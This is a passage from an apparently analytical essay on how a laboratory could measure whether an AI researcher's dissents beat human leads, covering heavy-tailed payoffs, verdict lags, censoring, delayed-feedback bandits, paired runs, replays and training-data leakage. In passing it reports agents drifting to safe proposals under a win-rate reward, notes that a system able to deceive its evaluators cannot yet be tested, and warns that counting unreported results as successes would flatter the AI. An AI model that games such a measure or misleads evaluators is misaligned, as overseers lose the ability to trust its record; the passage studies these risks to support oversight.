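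His broader point is right that a Pareto distribution, a plain power law with only large positive values in its tail, needs more cases than a stable distribution with the same exponent. At α = 1.5, using his κ of 0.631 for 100 cases, matching 30 normal cases takes up to about 550 Pareto cases, compared with 164 for the stable distribution. Payoffs from dissents are probably closer to the Pareto distribution, since a good idea can save far more than a bad one usually wastes.

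The computing saved by dissents has a finite variance, because no dissent can save more than the laboratory has. The log-normal distribution that fits citations also has a finite variance. The average will therefore settle at the usual rate eventually. But Taleb shows that a wide enough log-normal behaves much like a power law at realistic sample sizes, so the eventual rate is little help to someone with a few hundred cases.

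### Skill that investors cannot find

Private equity investors have faced this problem for decades. A private equity firm raises a fund, invests it mostly in private companies, and raises another a few years later. Investors have to judge the firm from a handful of past funds. In venture capital, which backs young companies, returns are highly skewed.

Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, split the variation in fund returns into a part that stays with the firm, a part that funds share because they are open in the same years, and chance. They found large and lasting differences between firms. Expected returns after fees were 7 to 8 percentage points a year higher for firms in the top quarter than for those in the bottom quarter.

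Those differences are real but very hard to detect in a track record. In venture capital, lasting differences between firms made up only about 3.5% of the variation in returns. An investor would need to see 25 or more past funds to identify a top-quarter firm with reasonable certainty.

| Firms with past returns in the top quarter | Chance that the firm's expected returns are also in the top quarter |
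|---|---|
| If returns were pure luck | 25% |
| Venture capital, after 5 funds | 37% |
| Buyouts of established companies, after 5 funds | 47% |
| Venture capital, after 50 funds | 53% |

No firm in the data had managed close to 50 funds. Also, two funds that were open during the same boom both look good, and this overlap explained about 44% of the apparent persistence in performance from one fund to the next. Similarly, an AI researcher can win ten disputes because of one correct belief.

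The comparison with dissents is loose. A fund already pools many investments, so a single fund's result should be steadier than a single dissent's. But fund managers have survived a good deal of competition, while an untested AI researcher could be much better or worse than its rivals. Korteweg and Sørensen conclude that investors need other information, such as how a firm is organised and who made which deals. A laboratory can similarly look at why an AI researcher's dissent succeeded, for example whether a large gain came about for the reason the researcher gave when it dissented.

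### Choosing a payoff measure

A laboratory can make its record of dissents stabilize sooner by giving large payoffs less weight, but every method of doing so loses information. Comparing researchers A and B shows how much the choice of method matters.

| Measure | Researcher A | Researcher B | What it throws away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | +8,500 hours | −7,900 hours | Nothing, but one case decides the result |
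| Wins | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | The size of every payoff |
| Ranks | 36% | 73% | How much larger one payoff is than the next |
| Logarithms | −8.4 | +13.3 | Most of the extra value of large payoffs |
| Payoffs capped at 1,000 hours | −500 hours | +1,100 hours | Everything above the cap |
| Separate records by stakes | Small 2 of 9, large 1 of 1 | Small 8 of 9, large 0 of 1 | A single overall score |

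Ranking the payoffs keeps their order but discards how much they differ. The laboratory sorts the ten cases by size, ignoring whether they were wins or losses, and numbers them from 1 for the smallest, with tied cases sharing their average rank. The score is the sum of the wins' ranks divided by the sum of all the ranks. Researcher A's large win gets rank 10 whether it saved 400 hours or 10 million, so the score reflects its size only slightly better than a plain count of wins does.

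Logarithms are the natural choice if payoffs follow the Q-model, in which a better researcher's payoffs are all larger by the same factor. Suppose all payoffs are positive and log-normal, with a standard deviation of 2 in their natural logarithms. The top 2% of cases then account for about 48% of the value. Detecting a researcher whose payoffs are typically twice as large as usual takes about 52 cases when comparing logarithms of payoffs and about 590 when comparing plain averages.

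That advantage disappears if the AI researcher's skill lies in finding the rare exceptions. In the Q-model, a high Q requires consistently good work. Janosov and colleagues also applied the model to film directors, and gave Christopher Nolan a Q of 1,719 for a series of hits. Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, got 4.8 because none of his other films did nearly as well. A laboratory that needed one success of that size would have been wrong to reject someone with Curtiz's record, at least if the success came from judgment rather than luck.

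Losses cause a further difficulty because negative numbers have no logarithm. Each score in the table is therefore the logarithm of the payoff's size in hours, with the minus sign restored for losses. The choice of unit affects the result. A 10,000-hour case counts 1.6 times as much as a 300-hour case when payoffs are measured in hours, but 2.4 times as much when they are measured in days.

A cap is easier to understand, but the choice of cap can decide which researcher looks better. Researcher B is ahead with a cap of 1,000 hours, but with a cap of 3,000 hours, A scores +1,500 and B scores −900. The laboratory should therefore fix the cap before it sees the results. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) describes a more flexible way to reduce the influence of extreme values in A/B tests. The method greatly reduced the variance while keeping the bias under control,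 but A/B tests can include millions of users, and the method may not work with only 50 dissents.

When the size of each payoff is uncertain, it helps to treat small and large measurements differently. Azevedo and colleagues recommend shrinking small measured gains strongly towards zero, because most ideas do little and a small gain is probably luck. When payoffs are heavy-tailed, a very large gain is more likely to be real, so they leave it almost unchanged. Applied to a dissent, this method can establish that the payoff really was 10,000 hours, but not that the AI researcher can find another like it.

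The measure can also change which dissents the AI researcher raises. Safdar and Saadeldin kept a change their agent made only if it improved on the best result so far. They concluded that this rule was the main reason the agent stuck to small, safe proposals. After a bold idea failed, it went back to minor adjustments for several turns. Rewarding an AI researcher for its win rate could similarly teach it to stop raising long shots like the filtering dissent.

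Rewarding the average doesn't necessarily improve the best ideas. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a system trained to generate research ideas, using the results of running them as feedback. Training raised the average reward but not the maximum, and the ideas became simpler and less varied. If most of the value lies in a few exceptional ideas, the average can rise without any improvement in the ideas that matter most.

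Keeping separate records for high-stakes and low-stakes dissents seems most useful for a laboratory, because the large cases stay visible without dominating the rest. The laboratory should sort dissents by the stakes recorded when each dissent was made. Sorting them by eventual payoff would put every large success in the high-stakes record and leave out the long shots that failed.

This can also greatly reduce the number of dissents the laboratory has to judge. Suppose the tenth of dissents with the highest stated stakes contains all the large payoffs. Success rates of 2% and 4% then become 20% and 40% within that group, and about 29 settled cases are enough to tell the two rates apart. The AI researcher still has to raise about 290 dissents to produce those 29, but the laboratory has to settle only the 29. The method fails if nobody foresaw the largest payoffs, because they will then be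 among the small-stakes dissents that the laboratory chose not to check.

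## How long a record takes to build

An AI researcher that raises 20 dissents a month will reach 153 in under eight months, but many of them may still be unresolved by then. The filtering dissent took six months to resolve, and some research disputes take years.

### From settled cases to months

Suppose the AI researcher raises d dissents a month and the lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of τ months. Under this distribution, an open dissent has the same chance of getting its verdict next month however long it has already waited. A dissent that is t months old has received its verdict with probability 1 − e^(−t/τ). Adding these probabilities for all the dissents of the first T months gives the expected number settled:

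N(T) = d[T − τ(1 − e^(−T/τ))]

The first term, dT, is the number of dissents raised, and the rest is the number still open. The number still open levels off at dτ, which is 240 for 20 dissents a month and a mean lag of one year. After that, the record grows by 20 cases a month but stays a year behind the dissents raised.

The table gives the months needed to reach 153 and 1,200 settled dissents. Under ideal conditions, 153 are enough to detect a 60% win rate. Allowing for wrong verdicts and related dissents raises the number needed to 1,200.

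| Mean lag | 153 settled, at 20 a month | 153 settled, at 200 a month | 1,200 settled, at 20 a month | 1,200 settled, at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 8 | 1 | 60 | 6 |
| One year | 17 | 5 | 72 | 14 |
| Three years | 26 | 8 | 93 | 23 |

With a three-year lag, the AI researcher has raised about 526 dissents by the time 153 have verdicts, so 7 in 10 are still open. For a record of 1,200 verdicts, the lag matters less than the rate of dissents, because raising that many dissents takes 60 months even if every verdict arrives immediately.

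The formula also holds only if every dissent is eventually settled for one side. If only 150 of every 240 are, the effective rate falls from 20 cases a month to 12.5, and 1,200 settled cases take 96 months, not counting any lag.

Raising ten times as many dissents cuts the wait to a tenth only when verdicts come quickly. When T is short compared with the lag, N(T) is roughly dT²/(2τ), so the time needed to reach a given number of cases is inversely proportional to the square root of d. At a three-year lag, a tenfold increase in dissents therefore cuts the wait for 153 cases from 26 months to 8 rather than 2.6.

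The columns for 200 a month also assume that the extra dissents come from new beliefs. If the AI researcher instead raises 100 dissents from each belief, up from ten, and the correlation stays at 0.2, the design effect rises from 2.8 to 20.8. The laboratory then needs about 8,800 settled dissents, which takes 44 months at 200 a month. That is only about a quarter less than the 60 months needed at the original rate, despite ten times as many verdicts a month.

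AI researchers return to the same idea repeatedly. In Anthropic's work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, 98% of the methods Claude proposed against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) relied on one published technique. A hundred disputes over variants of that technique would mostly test the same belief.

### How long different kinds of research take

Small machine-learning experiments give the fastest answers. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent improve the training of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The agent had a single measure to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment, so the setup suits disputes that can be settled by one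 number.

Experiments on larger models take longer, but still not very long. When Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours.

A laboratory may have to wait for a whole training run to finish before it can judge a dissent about how to train a frontier model from scratch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because hardware and algorithms keep improving, so a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Epoch AI also notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and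 a model's announcement. The laboratory sees its own results before the announcement, but it can't settle disputes about how users will behave until the model is released.

Replication, in which other researchers repeat an experiment to check the result, takes years in some fields. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The process took 197 weeks on average, with a median of 181, and the middle half of cases took between 102 and 257 weeks. Of the 197 weeks, laboratory work took 90, two rounds of peer review took 41, and designing the replications took 30. Preparation, analysis and writing took the rest.

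The team completed only 50 of the 193 experiments. None of the original papers described an experiment fully enough for the team to design a replication without asking for clarification, and the team could not get the original data for 68% of the experiments. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* reports that 11 of the 29 papers with a peer-reviewed replication plan never got a complete replication, and that work on four of those 11 stopped without any experimental result.

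Dissents that are never settled would delay a record more than dissents that are settled slowly. With 20 new dissents a month and a mean lag of 197 weeks, it would take about 29 months to collect 153 settled cases if every dissent were eventually settled. It would take about 64 months if only 50 in 193 ever were. An AI researcher's experiments on language models should be much easier to repeat than experiments on mice, provided someone kept the code and data.

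Some research takes far longer to be recognised. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for "sleeping beauties", papers that get few citations for years and then many. Citations of a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, on what is now called principal component analysis, began to rise sharply in 2002. Citations of a 1927 paper by Edwin Wilson, which introduced a confidence interval for proportions such as win rates, did so in 1999.

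Most papers peak early, but Ke and colleagues found no clear line between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that the probability of an awakening after a deep sleep falls as a power law with the length of the sleep. An exponential distribution would therefore model these lags poorly, and the table would understate how long the slowest cases take. But an experiment might have shown that an idea worked long before people noticed the paper.

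Medicine is the usual example of research being slow to reach practice, and the usual figure is 17 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on these lags and found few that were comparable. According to *How long does biomedical research take?*, three estimates of 17 years measured different, partly overlapping parts of the process.

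In *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) went back to the article that most people cite for the 17-year figure. That article's analysis gave 15.6 years from a landmark study until half of the eligible care followed the study's findings. The evidence took 6.3 years to reach reviews, papers and textbooks, and another 9.3 to reach practice. Newer work cited in *So what?*, an article on implementation science, found delays of between 13 years (doctors' advice to stop smoking) and 21 years (mammography) for five practices in cancer control.

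A laboratory should therefore say which events mark the start and end of its lag. For the filtering dissent, the lag could differ by years depending on whether it ends when someone trains the larger model or when the company filters all its training data.

### Sorting alignment questions by lag

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, includes questions at every point on this scale. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) separates "crisp" problems, which have a measurable outcome, from "fuzzier" ones that are much harder to verify. The lags in this table are rough estimates.

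| Question in dispute | What would settle it | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|
| Does a training method lower a small model's score on a deception test? | Training the model and running the test | Hours to days |
| Does the method also work on a production model? | Applying it at full scale | Weeks to months |
| Does the improvement survive extensive further training? | Completing that training and testing again | Months |
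| Does the method prevent failures too rare for any test to include? | Wide use of the model, with good reporting of incidents | Months to years |
| Was this line of research more useful than the alternative? | Years of later work that builds on it | Years to decades |
| Will the method control a system that can deceive its evaluators? | The existence of such a system | Unknown |

One idea can fall under several rows. Claude's best method for supervising a stronger model with a weaker one nearly closed the gap on chat tasks and did well on mathematics, but closed only about half the gap on coding. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that it tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method. A dissent in favour of this method could have been judged right or wrong depending on the result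 specified in its entry.

The third row is still unresolved for the methods against misbehaviour. Anthropic did not test whether these methods' gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

In the last row, only a more capable system could settle the question, so waiting doesn't help unless somebody builds one. Many such dissents would then become testable at about the same time. The results would depend on the same system and probably on a few shared assumptions, so they would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests. People might also be unable to interpret the results. Anthropic warns of an "alien science" in which models produce ideas that humans can no longer verify.

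### Why the first verdicts mislead

Statisticians call a case censored if it is still open when they analyse the data. If a dissent from March is still open after seven months, the laboratory knows that its lag is at least seven months, but not what the final lag will be. An open dissent is different from an undecided one, whose date of judgment has passed without a verdict for either side.

Leaving out censored cases gives too much weight to quick questions. Suppose the AI researcher dissents 20 times a month, half the time on quick questions with a mean lag of one week and half on slow ones with a mean lag of three years. If it wins 70% of the quick disputes and 20% of the slow ones, its true win rate is 45%, which makes it a worse guide than the lead.

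| Time since the record began | Quick dissents settled | Slow dissents settled | Win rate among settled dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 58 | 5 | 66% |
| 1 year | 118 | 18 | 63% |
| 2 years | 238 | 65 | 59% |
| 5 years | 598 | 308 | 53% |
| All cases settled | Half of the total | Half of the total | 45% |

The AI researcher looks good for two years. After about 13 months, it would pass the test on 153 cases, with around 96 wins when it needs 87. Its win rate would stay above 50% for more than eight years, even though every verdict in this example is correct.

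Early results can also be unrepresentative among questions of the same kind. Morris and colleagues cite a review of clinical trials in which positive results took four to five years to reach publication and negative or null results took six to eight. A count of the published trials after five years would therefore overstate the share of successes. The same can happen with dissents, because a gain on a benchmark is often visible at once, while people may take a year to admit that a promising direction has led nowhere.

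Measured lags also leave out unfinished cases. The cancer replications that never finished have no total duration, so an average over the finished ones probably understates how long a replication takes.

### Including the cases still open

The simplest precaution is to compare dissents from the same period. A copy of this AI researcher that started six months ago would have a win rate of 66%, while the original would have 53% after five years. A laboratory that looked only at these overall rates would prefer the copy, although the two are equally skilled. A fair comparison would use dissents that both raised in the same months, or dissents from each one's first six months, counting only results known by the end of those six months.

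This makes the comparison fair, but both figures are still too high. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can also use the open cases. For each age, it counts what happened to only those dissents that the laboratory has followed for that long.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the AI researcher raises all 240 of each year's dissents on 1 January. After two years, the laboratory has followed the first 240 for two years and the second 240 for one. The expected results below are rounded to whole cases.

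| Time since the dissent | Open at the start | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 480 | 182 | 126 |
| Second year | 86 | 5 | 19 |

The plain win rate is 187/332, or 56%. The survival estimate starts with the first year, in which the AI researcher won 182/480 (38%) of its dissents and lost 26%, leaving 36% open. In the second year it won 5/86 (6%) of the dissents that were still open and lost 22%. The chance of winning a dissent within two years is therefore

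0.38 + 0.36 × 0.06 = 0.40

The same steps give a 34% chance of losing one, and the other 26% stay open. Statisticians call these figures cumulative incidences. The better-known Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of cases still open at each age, but here the laboratory also has to distinguish two ways a case can end.

The second row shows a drop that the plain win rate hides. The AI researcher won 59% of the disputes settled in their first year but only 21% of those settled in their second. If it also wins 21% of the disputes still unsettled, which are 26% of the total, its final win rate will be about 45%. This estimate is extrapolated from 24 verdicts. The Wilson interval for the 21% runs from 9% to 40%, so the final win rate could plausibly lie between 42% and 50%.

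The method works only if open cases are open because they are recent. It fails if people put off judging the embarrassing ones, or if the AI researcher's newer dissents concern different questions. The date of judgment in each entry helps with the first problem. If the laboratory had also used those dates to keep separate records for quick and slow questions from the start, it would have seen in the first year that it knew almost nothing about the slow ones.

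### Delays that hide failures

Delay barely distorts an AI researcher's win rate if its wins and losses take equally long to settle. A researcher with a true win rate of 50% will then appear to win about 50% of its disputes at every date, though from fewer settled cases. But suppose its wins take three months to settle on average and its losses take two years. It will appear to win 78% of its disputes after one year and 70% after two. If a third of its losses never come to light, its apparent win rate will level off at 60%.

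Computer scientists study the same distinction in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the result of the option it chose. A laboratory is in a similar position when it decides in each dispute whether to follow the AI researcher or the lead. The standard measure of performance is regret, the payoff lost compared with always choosing the better option.

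Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to regret when payoffs come from a fixed random process, but multiplies it when an adversary can choose them. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) explains that the added regret in the random case depends on how many results are missing and does not grow with the length of the learning period. At 20 dissents a month and a mean lag of one year, about 240 results are missing at any time. The laboratory makes worse decisions without those results, but the total loss from the delay doesn't keep growing. This holds only if the AI researcher's skill and the kinds of dispute stay roughly the same, which is doubtful when models change every few months.

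Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) show in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* that the effect of a delay depends heavily on whether it is related to the result. If it is unrelated, a learner can in effect ignore the slowest half of the results. It then needs about twice as many decisions, plus a wait of about the median delay, even if some results never arrive.

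If the delay does depend on the result, the early results can favour the wrong option, so a learner has to wait for nearly all of them before it can rule out that the missing ones would change its choice. The bound then depends on the 1 − Δ/4 quantile of the delay instead of the median, where Δ is the smallest difference in average payoff between the best option and any other. Suppose following the AI researcher is right 55% of the time and following the lead 45%, so Δ is 0.10 and the quantile is 97.5%. If delays are exponential with a mean of one year, the median is about 8 months and the 97.5% quantile is about 44 months. These bounds leave out constant factors, so they give a rough comparison of the two cases rather than a forecast, but they suggest that a link between delay and result could add years to a laboratory's wait.

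Waiting longer does not help when a result never arrives. Manegueu and Vernade (2020), in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, study a setting in which a missing result counts as zero until it arrives. An option that always succeeds but whose successes nobody reports then looks identical to one that always fails. A laboratory would make this mistake if it counted every unconfirmed dissent as a failure, and the opposite mistake if it followed the AI researcher's advice and counted the absence of any reported result as a success.

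Comparing how long wins and losses take to settle can show whether one kind is settled sooner. It can't detect failures that nobody reports, so the laboratory has to pick some of the cases with no reported outcome at random and fund the work of settling them.

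## Getting more verdicts quickly

Running both sides' options in randomly chosen dissents brings verdicts sooner and can uncover hidden failures. A laboratory can get further evidence by replaying old decisions, splitting a large dispute into predictions about small experiments, and asking both sides for probabilities. These methods take fewer resources than running both options, but they give less direct evidence about who wins disputes.

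### Running both options

For each dissent it draws, the laboratory gives the AI researcher's option and the lead's option the same budget, then compares their results on the outcome named in the entry. It should draw dissents only after both sides have completed the entry, so that neither can take more care over the cases that will count. Leads should not be able to exempt dissents they consider hopeless, because the record would then leave out cases where a confident lead was wrong.

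Neither side should implement its own option, since people tend to work harder on ideas they like. A separate AI agent can implement both from written instructions. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), two AI models implemented the same 66 ideas for changing small machine-learning programs, and in 58 cases the two versions scored nearly the same. The exceptions included vague ideas that left important choices to the implementer, so the entry needs to state each option precisely.

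A fixed budget favours ideas that show results early. If the lead's method needs 5,000 hours of computing and the paired run stops at 1,000, the method may lose to a weaker idea. Paired runs also can't settle disputes with no measurable outcome.

### What a random sample would cost

Jaffe and Sherburn report that an average run by their best model cost $282, including computing at $2.50 an hour, while an average run by a human expert cost $9,123, mostly because of salary. Having AI agents carry out both options, with up to 40 H100-hours each, would cost about $564.

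Forty hours is a reasonable guess for an ordinary dispute. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 experiments that averaged about 65 H100-hours each. The average varied by type of experiment, from 16 hours for making a model run faster to about 407 for reinforcement learning on code.

Suppose one dissent in 20 is as large as the filtering one and needs 1,000 hours for each option. At the same prices, testing both options costs about $5,400 for that dissent, and the average across all 20 is about $804. Testing a random quarter of the dissents, or five a month, would cost about $4,000 a month, or $48,000 for 60 verdicts in a year.

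Sampling also reduces the problem of related dissents. If ten dissents come from each belief, a sampled dissent shares its belief with an average of 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 others in the sample. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect falls from 2.8 to 1.45. The 60 verdicts then carry as much information as about 41 independent ones, which is just enough to detect a 70% win rate if every verdict is correct. Verdicts on all 240 dissents would be equivalent to about 86 independent ones, so a quarter of the runs gives nearly half the information.

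Training the same model twice can give different results, however, so the better option sometimes loses. Averaging several runs of each option makes the verdict more accurate. The table shows what it takes to detect a 60% win rate, assuming that the true difference between the options is one standard deviation of the run-to-run variation, that the laboratory tests every dissent, and that the dissents are independent.

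| Runs of each option | Verdict accuracy | Dissents needed | Months at 20 a month | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 565 | 28 | $454,000 |
| 2 | 84% | 328 | 16 | $528,000 |
| 4 | 92% | 215 | 11 | $693,000 |

Single runs are cheapest, but repeating them shortens the wait because the AI researcher raises only 20 dissents a month. If results did not vary from run to run, 153 pairs would be enough and would cost about $123,000.

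A laboratory that can't afford this could spend the money only on cases that would otherwise stay undecided. In the earlier example of 240 dissents, the AI researcher won 90, lost 60 and had 90 undecided, so its win rate could be between 37.5% and 75%. Suppose the laboratory picks 30 of the undecided cases at random and does paired runs on them for about $24,000, and the AI researcher wins 12. At that rate it would win 36 of the 90, which puts the estimate for all 240 at (90 + 36)/240, or 52.5%, with a margin of about 5 points either way. This works only if experiments can settle the 90 disputes.

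### Replaying old decisions

In a replay, the laboratory takes a past decision whose result it knows, gives the AI researcher only the evidence available at the time, and asks what it would do. If the AI researcher chooses differently from the human, the laboratory can use the known result to judge the dissent immediately.

Running the model costs little, but reconstructing the evidence takes staff time. If the two sides disagree on a third of decisions, getting 153 disputes requires about 460 replays. If each replay takes an hour, the staff time would cost about $55,000 at $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn use for experts' salaries.

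The closest published example is Anthropic's comparison at 129 moments, which used only moments when the researcher had taken a detour. A fairer replay would draw from all decisions, but the laboratory usually knows only the result of the option somebody chose. If it includes the filtering decision because another team later saw an effect, it is partly choosing cases by their outcome, since the decision might never have entered the set if the larger model had shown no effect. An AI researcher that always favoured the rejected option would score very well on such a set.

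*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the same problem in forecasting, where people write questions about the past knowing what happened next. It recommends keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed. It also found that search engines can reveal later events despite a date limit. One search returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of 6 January 2021.

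### When the model already knows the result

A more serious problem is leakage, in which the model's training data contained information about the outcome. What looks like good judgment may then be partly recall. This can happen even if the exact question wasn't in the training data, since a later paper that treats filtering as standard practice would be enough of a hint.

A small amount of leakage can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the true outcome:

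leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

If a model has absorbed a share w of the outcome, the leak cuts its Brier score (the squared error of its forecast) by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose that without the leak the model would have given filtering a 30% chance of working, and filtering worked. With w at 0.5, the forecast rises to 65% and the squared error falls from 0.49 to about 0.12, which is three-quarters of the reduction that a full leak would give.

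The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, which the usual check would count as a sign of leakage. Scores can fall this way without leakage because training data are more informative about the period close to the cutoff and become stale after that.

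They propose two better tests. The first checks for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, because real knowledge should fade gradually while memorised answers stop at once. This test needs many replays close to the cutoff, which a single laboratory may not have.

The second test uses a control model whose training ended before any of the replayed results appeared. Suppose the tested model's average squared error rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.22 after it, while the control's rises from 0.20 to 0.24 over the same dates. The control's increase of 0.04 is due to its knowledge going out of date, so the other 0.03 of the tested model's increase is due to leakage. Without leakage, the tested model's error before the cutoff would have been about 0.18. This works only if the two models' errors would change by the same amount over time without leakage. A control too weak to benefit from recent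 knowledge would make leakage look larger than it is.

Zhang and Stadie checked these methods on pairs of models, deliberately training one model in each pair on leaked answers. The tests detected the leaks and did not flag the clean models. Among frontier models, the researchers found one sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five models would have looked suspicious under the usual check, but the tests found no significant leakage in them at the cutoffs tested.

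Asking the same question in many wordings can also reveal partial leakage, but it can't measure how much has leaked and misses answers the model has fully memorised. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) instead relates a model's forecasts to how much of each outcome it has memorised. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits the model's stated reasons into claims and checks the date of each. According to the paper, telling a model to ignore later knowledge fails because models can't reliably identify when they learned something.

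The simplest protection is to replay only decisions whose results appeared after the AI researcher's training cutoff. If its training data ended six months ago, that leaves six months of results. A two-year-old decision with a recent result qualifies, but the training data may include relevant work published after the decision. Each new model has a later cutoff, so the laboratory has to discard some replays and collect new ones.

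### Splitting a dispute into near predictions

The filtering dispute is partly about whether small models are too weak to show an effect. The laboratory could test that by trying a change to the training data that is known to make large models more truthful on the small ones. Suppose this takes 50 hours of computing. Before the test, both sides write down what they expect and how the result would change their minds.

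| Probability | AI researcher | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| The small models miss the known effect | 80% | 30% |
| Filtering works on the larger model, if they miss it | 36% | 15% |
| Filtering works on the larger model, if they show it | 6% | Under 1% |

These numbers are consistent with the 30% and 5% in the original entry, where the larger comparison was worth running at any chance above 10%. If the small models miss the known effect, the lead's estimate rises to 15% and the lead should approve the comparison. If the small models show the effect, the AI researcher's estimate falls to 6% and it should withdraw its objection. Either way, the two can decide whether to run a 1,000-hour experiment after 50 hours of computing, though they won't yet know whether filtering works.

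The test is this useful only because both sides stated their conditional estimates in advance. Without them, the loser could call the result irrelevant. Many disputes have no easy test that would change anybody's decision. Ten predictions from one dispute also provide far less evidence than ten separate dissents, and success at short-term predictions may not carry over to questions that take longer to resolve.

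*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) shows how to organise such predictions on a larger scale. Six AI models, working alone or in teams, read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. Before anything ran, they specified a statistic, a threshold and the probability of passing it for each experiment. Separate agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, so the record didn't depend on which ideas seemed promising. When a model worked alone, a set of five experiments cost about $15, or $3 each.

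The choice of threshold can decide the verdict. In one group, four proposals tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three AI reviewers thought all four results supported the idea. Three proposals required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 points and failed. Across the study, reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold. Both sides of a dispute should therefore agree on one threshold, and the laboratory should keep the measured result as well as whether it passed.

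### Probabilities instead of objections

A laboratory can also ask the AI researcher and the lead for a probability before every scheduled experiment, whether or not they disagree about running it. This takes a minute or two per experiment and could easily produce more settled questions each month than dissents do.

These questions are more informative when the two probabilities are further apart. Suppose the lead always says 50%, and the AI researcher's probabilities are exactly right. If the AI researcher says 60%, the running ratio of their scores takes about 149 results on average to reach 20. If it says 70%, the ratio takes about 36.

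Kanke's results suggest that current models can make useful forecasts of this kind. The proposing models had an average Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based on how often experiments on the other papers passed. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well, so the proposer's own reading and literature search produced no measurable gain. Averaging the forecasts of six models gave a score of 0.179, so a laboratory could compare an AI researcher's probability with an easily obtained outside estimate.

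Good forecasts don't necessarily lead to good choices. The experiment a model ranked first was also the one AI auditors valued most in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the model had written down first did about as well as using its ranking. Forecasting scheduled experiments also produces no verdicts on the options the lead rejected, which most dissents are about.

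### What quick tests show about current models

On *TasteVal*, the experts' best attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores. This estimate comes from seven of the eight tasks because Opus 5.5 refused the other one. The interval of 1.15 to 4.37 is wide mainly because results often differ enormously between tasks.

Real research rarely comes with a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's factor fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison experts had been able to see their scores. Still, the drop suggests that results from tasks with clear scores overstate how well a model would do in a vaguer dispute.

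Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between runs in their first experiment, and later ignored single-run gains smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. An AI researcher that rarely repeats experiments may object to a decision because of a difference that is only noise.

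Bansal and colleagues tested whether models can predict an experiment's results without running it. AI models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight small machine-learning tasks. Half the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The researchers excluded failed runs and unusable predictions, which left 269 changes. Opus 5.5, the best of five models, predicted the direction of the change in score correctly in 82% of cases, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variance in the results (R² = 0.49). Its R² ranged from 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

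All five models underestimated large effects. For a change twice the typical size, Opus 5.5 predicted on average only about 1.2 times the typical size. A laboratory should not scale the predictions up in response, because any forecaster with imperfect information will underestimate the largest effects, and a perfectly calibrated one with the same R² (0.49) would underestimate them even more. Bansal and colleagues regressed predictions on results and found a slope of 0.61. Regressing results on predictions gives a slope of 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, so when Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 10 points, the laboratory should expect about 8.

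Each change ran only once, so noise probably hides some of the models' skill. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this noise by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. Across 1,173 experiments, they found that the models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the best that noise allows.

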